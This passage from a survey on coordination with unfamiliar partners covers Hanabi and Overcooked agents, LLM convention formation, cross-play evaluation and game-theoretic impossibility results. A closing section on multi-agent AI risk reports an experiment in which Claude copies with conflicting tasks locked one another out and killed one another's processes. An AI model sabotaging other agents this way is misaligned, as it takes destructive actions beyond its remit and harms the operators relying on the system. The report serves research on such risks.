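The small version of Hanabi with red and blue hints shows why this can help. Suppose the instruction is that red means "play", and the language model gives playing a probability of 0.8 after a red hint and 0.2 after a blue one. With λ = 0.1, playing after red gets an advantage of 0.1 × log(0.8/0.2), or about 0.14. At the start of training, playing and discarding succeed equally often, so this advantage is enough to make the receiver play after red. The sender then learns to hint red for playable cards.

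Every seed therefore leads to the same code. Once the code is in place, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0, so a bonus of 0.14 has no further effect. The prior determines which convention is adopted only when the options are about equally good.

A partner must still share the convention, and agreeing on an instruction is a form of prior coordination, but people can state the instruction in a sentence instead of training agents over millions of games.

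### A Hanabi agent that reads text

Sudhakar and colleagues used language for a different purpose, to transfer skills from one version of Hanabi to another. Most Hanabi agents receive the state of the game as a long string of bits, whose layout changes with the number of players. The list of moves also grows, from 20 with two players to 48 with five, so such an agent built for one version cannot play another.

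Their agent, R3D2, instead reads a description of the hint tokens, lives, stacks, discards and visible hands, along with what it knows about its own cards. Each possible move is also a short text, such as "reveal blue to player 2". A small pretrained language model helps convert the description and the move into two lists of numbers, f(s) and g(a), and the estimated value of the move is their inner product:

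Q(s, a) = f(s) · g(a)

The agent calculates this for every legal move and usually plays the one with the highest value. An extra player only adds text to read and moves to compare, so the same network works with two to five players.

R3D2 learns by ordinary self-play, which usually produces private codes. Yet Sudhakar and colleagues report that it cooperated with separately trained copies, R3D2 agents trained with a different number of players, and agents built on other algorithms. They attribute this to its use of text and its network design. Training with different numbers of players also helped it extend simpler two-player strategies to the five-player game.

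### Interpreting a teammate

Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, used GPT-5 to recognise a teammate's type in Overcooked. They trained five types of cook, including one that favoured filling pots and one that favoured fetching plates, and then trained a best response to each type.

Their method, ReCollab, works in these steps:

1. The agent plays its default policy for the first 20 of 400 timesteps while a program measures the teammate's behaviour, such as how long it stands near the plates.
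2. The program describes these measurements in words. It keeps only the measurements that best distinguished the types in earlier games.
3. It searches a database of earlier games for the five most similar descriptions.
4. GPT-5 receives the description, a summary of how each type usually behaves and the five labelled examples, and names a type.
5. The agent switches to the best response to that type for the rest of the game.

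The table gives the share of teammates each method identified correctly, and then the average return. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, used the same measurements. PLASTIC is Barrett and colleagues' method of updating beliefs about types.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without examples | 66%, 103.2 | 39%, 149.6 | 35%, 66.4 |
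| ReCollab | 92%, 120.8 | 77%, 181.6 | 96%, 146.4 |
| PLASTIC | 81%, 119.2 | 69%, 200.8 | 58%, 133.6 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 129.6 | 69%, 200.8 | 81%, 140.0 |
| True type known from the start | 188.0 | 272.0 | 188.0 |

GPT-5 did poorly without the examples, so its general knowledge of kitchens and people was not enough to tell the types apart. With the examples, it was the most accurate method in two of the three kitchens, but logistic regression earned a higher return in two of the three. The differences in return between ReCollab and logistic regression were small compared with the variation in scores between runs.

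Correct identification did not guarantee a high return either. In Coordination Ring, ReCollab identified its teammate's type correctly 96 per cent of the time but earned 42 points less than an agent that knew the type from the start. Wallace and colleagues found that longer observation periods lowered returns, and suggest that a pair can get stuck in a poor pattern before the agent switches policy. Every teammate belonged to one of the five known types, so the test did not show whether a language model handles new types of teammate better than a classifier does.

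### Conventions in populations of models

Language models can also form conventions by interacting with one another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the naming experiments that Centola and Baronchelli had run with people. In each round, two of 24 agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if their choices matched and losing them if not. The agents could see their last five encounters but were not told that they belonged to a group or that their partners changed.

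Each group consisted of copies of one model: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the models developed group-wide conventions, and all except Llama 2 did so by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no detectable preference at first. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents responded to their early encounters. In one test with the letters M and Q, an agent that had chosen M and then Q, while its partners chose Q and then M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. A symmetry-equivariant policy would have given the same figure in both cases. Agents almost always repeated a letter that had just produced a match, so small differences like this could grow until the whole group used the favoured letter.

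The researchers then added committed agents that always used a different letter from the rest. The model populations had no single threshold like the 25 per cent that Centola and colleagues reported for people. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on the model and on which letter the group was already using, and favoured letters were harder to displace. Some Llama 3.1 groups needed no committed agents, because they abandoned the less favoured letter on their own.

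Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been reproducing descriptions of such experiments from their training data. They gave 14 models the rules and asked what the game resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the strategy, and many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that agreement was partly built into the simulation, whose code narrowed an agent's stored options to the matching letter after each success.

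In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that repeating a successful choice is enough for agreement only between two fixed partners. In a population, different pairs match on different letters, so the group would never agree if everyone stuck to their first success. When asked, every model they tested assumed that it had a single partner. An agent also can't work out which letter should win just from knowing the game. A group following a remembered script would have no reason to give in to a committed minority, or to drop an established letter spontaneously as the Llama 3.1 groups did.

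The reply makes it unlikely that the groups were reproducing a known result, but it leaves open whether the agents would have repeated successful choices if they had not read that this works. That question matters for claims that the conventions arose spontaneously. It matters less for predicting whether deployed models will coordinate, since they will have the same knowledge. People also bring prior knowledge to coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium in them.

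## How coordination with unseen partners is measured

An agent's success with one kind of partner is often poor evidence that it will succeed with another. Copies of one language model can agree on a letter, for example, but this does not show how well the model would coordinate with a different model or with a person. Tests of agents trained by reinforcement learning have the same limitation. The most convenient unfamiliar partner for such an agent is one trained by the same method from a different random seed. Researchers can also use agents trained by other methods, which are less familiar, build a separate population of test partners, or recruit people.

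### Another seed of the same method

Researchers usually summarise a cross-play matrix by averaging the entries off the diagonal. For *m* runs of a two-player game, the average is

(1/(m(m − 1))) Σ_{j≠k} J(πⱼ¹, πₖ²)

This average can hide patterns in the scores. Suppose nine of ten runs score 20 with one another, and the tenth scores 0 with all of them. Of the 90 entries off the diagonal, 18 are 0, so the average is 16. It would also be 16 if every pair scored 16. The full matrix distinguishes these cases, because a single incompatible run produces one row and one column of low scores. Separate blocks of high scores would instead suggest groups of runs with different conventions.

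The entries are not independent, because each agent appears in many of them. Forkel and colleagues point out that studies commonly ignore this when estimating errors. In the example, treating all 90 entries as independent gives a standard error of about 0.85, even though every zero involves the same run. Forkel and colleagues recommend splitting the runs into pairs so that no agent appears twice. Ten runs then give only five results, four of 20 and one of 0, and the standard error rises to 4. The average over the whole matrix is still unbiased, so only the error estimate needs correcting.

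Playing more games with the same agents does not reduce the uncertainty, which comes from having so few agents. Training more of them is slow. Each of Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi runs took more than 40 hours with two players and more than 100 with five, so they kept the usual calculation for their record scores. Their two-player average of 24.45 comes from four runs.

A high score with partners trained from other seeds shows that a method does not depend on a lucky seed. But the agents still share code and settings, so they may also share habits that nobody else has, as Hu and colleagues' self-play agents apparently did in Hanabi.

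### Another method

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, argued that researchers relied too heavily on partners from the same method. They call that test intra-algorithm cross-play, and propose inter-algorithm cross-play, in which the partners come from different methods. To compare the two, they paired 128 Hanabi agents from nine methods and had every pair play 2,500 games. They also ran a harder test in which all the partners came from three self-play methods that nobody had designed for play with strangers. The table gives average scores for four of the nine methods:

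| Training method | Self-play | Same method | Other methods | Ordinary self-play methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | not scored |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-belief learning had the highest score of all nine methods when its agents were paired with agents from separate runs of the same method, and the lowest when they were paired with agents from other methods. Its separate runs learn nearly the same policy, but nothing leads other methods to that policy. A low score within a method does not reliably predict a low score with other methods either, since SAD agents did better with other methods than with one another. Across the nine methods, the correlation between the two kinds of cross-play score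 was only 0.24.

In Lucas and Allen's Any-Play method, two agents train together, and one receives a random number at the start of each game. The pair earns extra reward if the second agent can work out the number from how the first one plays. The first agent therefore develops several distinct styles, and the second learns to accommodate them. Only the second agent is tested.

Inter-algorithm scores depend on which methods are in the pool, so they cannot be compared between studies. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 74 used some version of SAD and five used off-belief learning. Off-belief learning's score of 5.2 therefore does not show that it coordinates badly with all partners. Off-belief agents did well with the human proxies in Dizdarević and colleagues' later challenge.

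### Scoring an agent against what its partner allows

Testers can also choose a held-out population to represent the partners they care about. Raw scores with these partners are hard to interpret because some can earn far more than others, as the most self-sufficient cooks did in Jing and colleagues' tests.

Best-response normalisation corrects for this by dividing the agent's score with a partner by the best score that anyone could get with that partner:

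J(πₑ, π) / J(BR(π), π)

An agent that earns 60 of the 80 points possible with one partner scores 0.75. If it earns 90 of the 200 points possible with another, it scores only 0.45.

Normalisation can change which agent ranks higher. This agent averages 75 points and has a normalised score of 0.60. Another agent that earns 40 points with the first partner and 120 with the second averages 80 points, but its normalised score is 0.55.

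Neither average shows whether an agent learned anything about its partner during the test. Jing and colleagues measured this by taking an agent's average return in its last 20 episodes with a partner and subtracting its average in the first 20.

### How ZSC-Eval chooses test partners

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, developed a way to choose held-out partners for Overcooked and a football game. They were concerned that test partners are not really new if they come from the same process as the training partners. Their program first creates candidates with private preferences, using the reward

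r_w = r + w · φ

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, φ records events such as picking up a plate, and *w* sets how much each event raises or lowers the candidate's reward. Because the formula includes *r*, the candidate is still rewarded for finishing the task. A second agent trains alongside each candidate on *r* alone and serves as the candidate's approximate best response.

The program then selects candidates that require different responses. Two cooks can have different habits and still need the same kind of help, so it compares their best responses instead of the cooks. For each best response, it records how often each event occurs during play in a list of numbers θ. It fills a matrix with the dot products θᵢ · θⱼ and looks for a group of candidates whose matrix has a large determinant. For two lists scaled to length 1, the determinant is 1 − (θ₁ · θ₂)², which is 0 if the responses are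 identical and 1 if they have no events in common.

To vary partners' skill, the program adds an earlier version of each chosen partner that allows about half the score. An agent's final result is the average of the middle half of its normalised scores, which reduces the influence of outliers but can hide serious failures. An agent that scored 0.9 with 15 of 20 partners and 0 with the other five would still have a final result of 0.9.

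Wang and colleagues compared their results with a trial in which people played with agents from five methods. The table shows how closely each kind of test partner reproduced the order of the methods with people, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.60 |
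| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

COLE ranked first in Counter Circuit with self-play partners but fourth with people. The ZSC-Eval partners produced rankings much closer to those with people, although five methods in two kitchens are too few to show that these partners can generally replace people. One of the five methods, hidden-utility self-play, trains with partners that have private preferences, like ZSC-Eval's, which may give it an advantage on this test.

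Wang and colleagues also found that the methods performed almost equally well in two standard kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages. Relative to the best response, agents did worse with expert partners than with less skilled ones, and larger training populations helped less with experts. The researchers suspect that the populations contained too few kinds of expert. The quality of their own test also depends on whether its designer chooses events that capture how real partners will differ.

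### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

Agents can get a low cross-play score without having incompatible conventions. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two bulbs, one that lights up for a cat and one for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. He can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses, so they do not need a convention.

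Self-play agents still failed with unfamiliar partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs its own partner used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in Overcooked by training ten agents with ordinary self-play and ten with varied starting states. They repeatedly paired the agents in the second group with one another and saved every tenth state of their games. Each of these agents then trained with a copy of itself, starting from randomly chosen saved states. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they had no direct way to develop a shared convention.

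| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary | Gap from self-play | Cross-play, varied starts | Gap from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 2 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 0 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 118 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 61 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 104 | 140 | 44 |

Two of the kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. Varied starts removed 87 per cent of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58 per cent in Counter Circuit and 40 per cent in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence for this is strongest in Forced Coordination, while clashing conventions could still explain much of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring.

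The agents with varied starts had practised in situations that their future test partners helped create. This makes the experiment useful for diagnosing failures, but designers working separately could not use the same procedure.

OvercookedV2 makes communication necessary. Besides having a restricted view, cooks start in random places, the recipe varies, and delivering the wrong dish costs 20 points. Without that penalty, a cook who could not see the recipe could simply make each dish in turn. Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of kitchen:

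- In Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can pay to reveal it by pressing a button.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can use this to build a code as they play.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback, so one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other chooses.

The table gives cross-play scores in the simpler version of each kitchen:

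| Training method | Grounded Coordination | Test-Time Protocol Formation | Demo Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | −55 | −81 | 36 |
| Self-play with varied starts | −17 | −55 | 112 |
| Other-play | 4 | −3 | 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 46 | 6 | 1 |

Ordinary self-play agents scored between 145 and 172 with their training partners in these kitchens, and every method fell well short of that. Varied starts still helped a great deal in Demo Cook, so unfamiliar situations are evidently still part of the difficulty there. Technical choices matter too, since Benintendi and colleagues' other-play agents later did much better in Demo Cook with a differently centred view.

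### A comparison with equal training budgets

The *JaxAHT* study of September 2026 compared seven methods for training with varied partners, including FCP, CoMeDi, COLE and ROTATE. It also compared two methods that explicitly model partners, LIAM and MeLIBA, with an ordinary recurrent agent. The tasks were two sizes of a foraging game, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks.

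For each method and task, the researchers tried 140 combinations of settings, or all 90 available combinations for FCP. They chose the best combination using validation partners that were not used in training or the final test. Each of the seven methods then had 195 million timesteps to train its partners and ego agent, or 390 million in Coordination Ring, where learning is slower. The final results came from five seeds and used best-response normalisation.

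Faster software made a search on this scale practical. Training 300 LIAM agents took about two hours, instead of an estimated 202 hours with the older software. The search was worthwhile because the settings greatly affected scores.

No method did best on every task, but ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi each came first on at least one. FCP and TrajeDi did surprisingly well, given that researchers had developed adversarial diversity to overcome these two methods' weaknesses. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing budgets less carefully.

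The test partners may also have favored some methods. They included hand-written programs, agents based on human play, and agents trained by ordinary self-play and by CoMeDi. FCP trains with self-play agents, so both FCP and CoMeDi may have been tested with partners much like those they had trained with.

Explicit partner models helped mainly in Overcooked, where MeLIBA clearly outperformed the ordinary recurrent agent in both kitchens. The researchers suggest this is because the cooks take complementary roles, so the best response differs sharply between partners. The models made little difference in foraging and lowered scores in small Hanabi, possibly because learning to model a partner interferes with learning to score points.

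The study also exposed a problem with normalisation. To estimate the best possible score with each test partner, the researchers trained an agent with that partner alone for 10 million timesteps. They paired each of these agents with every partner and kept the highest score for each partner. Some agents in the main comparison still scored higher than these estimates, probably because experience with many partners had taught them skills that were hard to learn from one.

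The researchers raised their estimates to match. If the estimated best score with a partner rises from 80 to 100, the normalized score of an agent that earned 60 drops from 0.75 to 0.60. The true maximum may be higher still. Underestimating the best score can also affect training. ROTATE, for example, searches for partners with whom the ego agent scores far below the best response, so it could overlook a partner whose best response it underestimates.

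### Earlier claims of progress

Many of the gains reported in the original Overcooked kitchens may reflect better handling of unfamiliar situations. This skill is useful with any partner, since a cook that freezes when a plate is in an unexpected place is little help. But the gains are weak evidence that a method can handle clashing conventions. Kang and colleagues' results in Multi-Destination Spread are more relevant to that, because agents there failed with strangers mainly when the strangers divided up the goals differently.

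A new method's lead may also depend on how well its developers tuned the older methods. IPPO, for example, seemed unable to coordinate with strangers in Hanabi until Forkel and colleagues raised its entropy coefficient. Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking more closely than its competitors. *JaxAHT* did not test state blocking or Cross-Environment Cooperation, so it is unknown how much of either method's reported advantage would remain if every method had the same tuning and training budget.

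## Whether coordination with arbitrary partners is possible in principle

Better training and tuning can raise an agent's scores with unfamiliar partners, but they cannot remove every failure. Suppose two players must pull the same lever out of ten equal ones. If an agent pulls each lever *i* with probability *pᵢ*, that is also its chance of matching a partner who always pulls lever *i*. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/10 or less. Every policy therefore has some partner it matches at most one time in ten, and choosing uniformly at random is the best an agent can do in the worst case.

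Repetition makes this partner easy, because the agent can copy its last lever. But if the partner is copying too, they may swap levers forever. The table shows what happens when Alice and Bob start on different levers:

| | Bob never changes lever | Bob copies Alice's last lever |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice never changes lever** | They always miss | They match from round 2 |
| **Alice copies Bob's last lever** | They match from round 2 | They always miss |

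Deciding who should copy is thus another coordination problem. Alice and Bob can solve it by each randomly copying the other half the time, which gives an even chance after every miss that exactly one of them moves. Finding a learning rule that works with every possible partner is much harder.

### Partners that adapt

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, proved that no learning rule can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner. They judge a learner by its adaptive regret, which is the long-run average payoff it could have earned by playing the best single action from the start, minus the average it actually earned. This measure accounts for the fact that the partner might have behaved differently had the learner played that action.

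Some partners make regret unavoidable because they never forgive. In one of Loftin and Oliehoek's examples, Alice chooses left or right and Bob chooses left, right or a safe option:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right | Bob: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: left** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice: right** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible Bob plays left until Alice first plays right, then plays safe forever. Another plays right until Alice first plays left, then plays safe forever. Alice has to make her first move before she knows which Bob she has met, and that move decides whether she can earn 2 per round or only 1. The best she can guarantee is an average of 1.5, by tossing a coin and sticking with the result.

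Loftin and Oliehoek therefore turned to forgiving partners, which they call open-ended. If Alice settles on one action for good, an open-ended Bob gives her the same long-run average payoff whatever she did before. One such partner uses fictitious play, replying as well as he can to the overall frequencies of her past moves. If she has played left 1,000 times and then switches to right, he follows her once she has played right more than 1,000 times.

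Even this much forgiveness is not enough. In a game with *N* levers that pays 1 for a match, with *N* at least 3, every learning rule has an open-ended partner that causes an adaptive regret of at least

½ [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²

where δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. With ten levers, the bound is almost 0.32. Some lever would have earned Alice 1 per round in the long run, but she averages no more than about 0.68.

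The proof constructs a different Bob depending on whether Alice ever settles on a lever:

- If she always settles eventually, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly done so. With ten levers, there is at least one that she settles on no more than one time in ten. From then on, Bob pulls that lever whenever she pulled it in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. Alice has most likely settled on another lever, where she matches one time in ten.
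- If she never stops switching, Bob plays at random each time she tries a new lever, for longer than she is likely to stay with it. He would match her if she waited, but she nearly always leaves too soon.

If Alice sometimes settles and sometimes does not, at least one of these partners still causes substantial regret.

Bob must know Alice's learning rule to do this, so the theorem rules out a guarantee of coordination but doesn't show that failure is likely. If Alice's rule only sometimes settles, it may also be impossible to write a program that plays Bob's part. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether some computable rule could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

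### Beliefs that include the truth

If players' initial beliefs allow for what their partners actually do, learning by Bayes' rule eventually makes their predictions accurate. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, also showed that play then approaches an equilibrium, provided that the players know their own payoffs and maximise their expected payoffs.

A simple case shows why the predictions improve. Suppose Bob's strategy involves no randomness and Alice initially gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each time Bob makes a move she thought at most 50 per cent likely, the probability she gives his true strategy at least doubles. That probability never falls and cannot exceed 1, so he can make such moves at most nine times. The equilibrium they reach may still be a poor one, as when two players in the Hi-Lo game always choose Low and predict each other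 perfectly.

It is hard for Alice to include Bob's true strategy among those she considers possible, because his strategy depends on what he believes about her. Suppose each thinks the other pulls lever A with some fixed but unknown probability and otherwise pulls B. Each pulls the lever they think the other is more likely to pull next. Alice's initial belief favours A by half an observation, and Bob's favours B by the same amount. She pulls A and he pulls B in round 1, and they swap in every later round, so they never choose the same lever. Each comes to believe that the other pulls A or B with nearly equal probability, although the choices strictly alternate, because neither considered that the other might also be learning.

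Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if players' beliefs are diverse enough, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain they would not play. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result.

Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly choose between two levers. Suppose also that Alice can learn to predict any partner she considers possible, and that Bob considers her actual strategy possible. If her beliefs are as diverse as his, she also considers possible a contrarian that always pulls the lever her strategy does not. After enough rounds with the contrarian, Alice would predict its next lever and pull the same one. But then she would no longer be following her strategy. This contradiction means that Bob must have ruled out her best strategy.

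A contrarian partner would be unusual in a coordination game, since it gives up its own reward to avoid a match. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every possible way of playing. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

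In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) made no assumptions about the form of players' beliefs. In their main example, Alice wins a prize if two pennies match and Bob wins one if they differ, and neither knows exactly how much the other values the prizes. Foster and Young proved that if this uncertainty is small, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

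If Bob could predict that Alice would show heads, he would show tails, and if she could predict that, she would show tails too. Accurate predictions are therefore possible only if the players randomise. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when two options have equal value. An exact tie has probability zero when the values are drawn from a continuous range. The full proof extends this argument to players who plan ahead.

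The argument does not apply to players who want to match. If Alice expects Bob to pull A, she pulls A, and if Bob predicts this, he has a reason to pull A too, which supports her prediction. Even in competitive games, players can do better by giving up perfect rationality. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003) describes players who test hypotheses about their opponents, replace those that fail and choose nearly optimal replies. If all players learn this way, they stay close to equilibrium most of the time without any prior knowledge of one another.

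### Learning from a population's games

An outsider who cannot deduce a group's conventions may be able to learn them by watching. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, estimated how many games this would take. Their players have private payoffs and play a fixed number of rounds, and the population meets two conditions:

- Members are consistent. Whoever the partner is, a member earns on average almost as much as the best single action would have earned against the moves that partner made.
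- Members are compatible. Any two of them do nearly as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

Such a population can still be closed to strangers. Its members may open each game with a handshake, a sequence of *k* moves that they use to signal what they want, and fall back on a cautious learning rule if the partner responds incorrectly. With *N* actions, two players can produce *N*²ᵏ openings, which is a million for ten actions and three moves. In that example, an agent that has never seen the opening it needs can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If its records cover half the openings and all are equally likely, it fails about half the time. The number of games it must watch therefore grows in proportion to *N*²ᵏ.

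However, the agent only has to imitate the population at the start of the game. In Loftin and colleagues' method, it imitates a member for the first *t* rounds, long enough for the pair to establish a good outcome. It then commits to a fixed mix of actions, chosen so that the partner's best reply earns on average at least as much as the partner did in those rounds. Because the partner is consistent, it ends up doing nearly that well.

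The main term in the amount of data this method needs is *N* to the power 2(*t* + 1), where *N* is the number of actions and *t* is the number of rounds imitated. With two actions, this term is 4,096 for a five-round opening and about 6 × 10⁶⁰ for an entire 100-round game. The guarantee covers the partner's payoff, which is also the agent's payoff in a team with a shared reward.

Members must be both compatible and consistent. If they are compatible but not consistent, they might punish one wrong move forever, so the agent would have to imitate them perfectly. Without compatibility, even consistent members might play badly together, so unlimited records might not contain a good outcome to copy.

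### When players are unsure which game they are in

All these results assume that the players know enough about the game itself. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that being almost sure which game they are playing may not be enough. Alice and Bob each choose A or B. Both gain *M* if they both choose A in the usual situation, or both choose B in a rarer one. If they match on the wrong action, both get 0. If they choose differently, whoever chose B loses *L*, which is more than *M*, and the other gets 0.

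Only Alice knows which situation they are in. If it is the rare one, her computer automatically sends Bob's a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Suppose each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, *M* is 1 and *L* is 2. The computers then send 100 messages on average, and each player sees how many their own computer has sent. Yet in the only equilibrium where Alice chooses A in the usual situation, both players always choose A.

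The reasoning starts with a Bob who has received no message. He is probably in the usual situation, so he chooses A. If Alice's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message or the reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, at 50.25 per cent, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. If the message was lost, Bob chooses A. Alice would therefore earn at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, on average by choosing B, while she never earns less than 0 by choosing A. She chooses A, which gives a Bob who received only one message the same reason to choose A, and the argument repeats for any number of messages. *Faulty Communication* finds that this conclusion also holds with more realistic timing of the messages.

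The conclusion depends on A being safe. If both players lost 2 from a mismatch, as they might in a team with a shared reward, they could use a simple plan in which Alice chooses B in the rare situation and Bob chooses B if he has received any message. Even when no reply comes, Alice expects about −0.51 from B and about −1 from A, so she keeps to the plan. The plan fails only when the first message gets lost, and it earns 0.97 on average in the rare situation. But always choosing A is still an equilibrium, so strangers would have to settle on the better plan.

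Research on zero-shot coordination usually assumes that the task is common knowledge, in effect that every designer trains with the same simulator. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) dropped this assumption and gave each agent its own slightly wrong version of the task. In the ten-lever game, for example, measurement errors might make one full-value lever look uniquely best to one agent and a different one look uniquely best to the other. The agents would then choose different levers and fail to coordinate.

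Anwar and colleagues treat the true task as a hidden part of the state and each agent's version of it as a private observation. This turns the problem into an ordinary Dec-POMDP, so existing training methods apply. Designers still need common knowledge of which tasks are possible and how errors in the agents' versions arise. In one test, though, agents coordinated well with only rough estimates of each other's error levels.

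One game has 16 rounds and three levers worth 5 on average, with a penalty of 2 for a miss. Agents may see the levers' values with errors. Those trained with one error level did well with partners that had the same level, but with a better-informed partner they did only as well as if both had the poorer information. Agents trained with many error levels could use the better information. When one saw the true values and the other's errors had a standard deviation of 5, they did about as well as if both had seen the true values. This training made little difference in a single-round version, where the agents had no chance to learn from each other's choices, or when only one of the two agents had received it.

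### Which partners make the problem solvable

Each guarantee depends on restricting who the partner can be:

| Restriction on the partner | What an agent can achieve | What it also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same choice | A match in every round after the first | To see the partner's choices |
| Shows what each action is worth within a limited time, whatever happened before | A long-run average as good as that of the best single action | Enough rounds to try every action |
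| Follows a strategy the agent considers possible | Accurate predictions in the long run | Beliefs that allow for the partner's own learning |
| Belongs to a consistent and compatible population | Nearly the payoff of an efficient equilibrium for the partner | Records that cover the population's opening moves |
| Comes from the same training method | The best return possible without shared labels | The same task and a shared way to break ties |

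Real partners rarely try to defeat an agent, so the worst cases in the proofs are unlikely. But well-meaning partners can violate these restrictions too. A partner that uses fictitious play violates the time limit in the second row, because the longer a game has lasted, the longer the partner may take to change its behavior.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting partners by their reasons for adapting instead. They might require Bob's strategy to be the simplest of the best replies to what he believes about Alice. If Bob is certain that Alice will always play left, he then has no reason to plan to punish her for playing right. They might also limit how many levels deep he reasons about her reasoning. Both ideas fit ordinary teammates better than the contrarians and endless delays in the proofs do, but Loftin and Oliehoek leave finding learning rules with guarantees for such partners to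 future work.

Shared human biases also narrow the range of likely partners, but an agent has to know what those biases are. For example, language models looked for the odd one out and chose Ontario, when people mostly chose Florida. An agent has to learn these biases from experience with people or from records of what they do.

Agents can also signal their intentions and repair mistakes, as people do when they name tangram figures. But a new signal helps only if the partners understand it the same way or the rules give it a meaning, as they do for the button that reveals the recipe in OvercookedV2. Repair requires feedback, time and a mistake that the team can recover from, so it can't help two drivers who swerve into each other on a narrow lane.

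## Miscoordination between independently developed AI systems

The narrow lane becomes an AI safety problem when programs from different companies drive the two cars. Both companies want their cars to get past safely, and each program may drive well among its own company's cars. The cars can still collide or block the road if each program wrongly predicts what the other will do.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define miscoordination as a failure in which agents share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. It differs from conflict, in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that is needlessly bad for at least one of them and no better for the others, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where they should compete, for example by fixing prices. Separately owned systems rarely have identical goals, but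 Hammond and colleagues treat the goals of two self-driving cars on the same road as similar enough to count, because avoiding a crash matters far more to both than getting slightly ahead.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that produced conflict rather than miscoordination. Three copies of a Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, so no combination of actions could satisfy all three. The agents locked one another out of the system and killed one another's processes. Misunderstanding made the conflict worse, because the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. With the model Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

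### Robotaxis from different makers

In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a standoff between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab, all driverless taxis. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes it as the first standoff involving three makers, after earlier ones involving two. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that it happened in Austin, Texas, on a street with parked cars on both sides (*无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, 2026). The Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed to make room and then returned, and the street stayed blocked.

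凤凰网 blames the lack of any way for different companies' cars to negotiate who goes first. That is plausible, but the evidence is a bystander's video, which cannot show what each program predicted the others would do.

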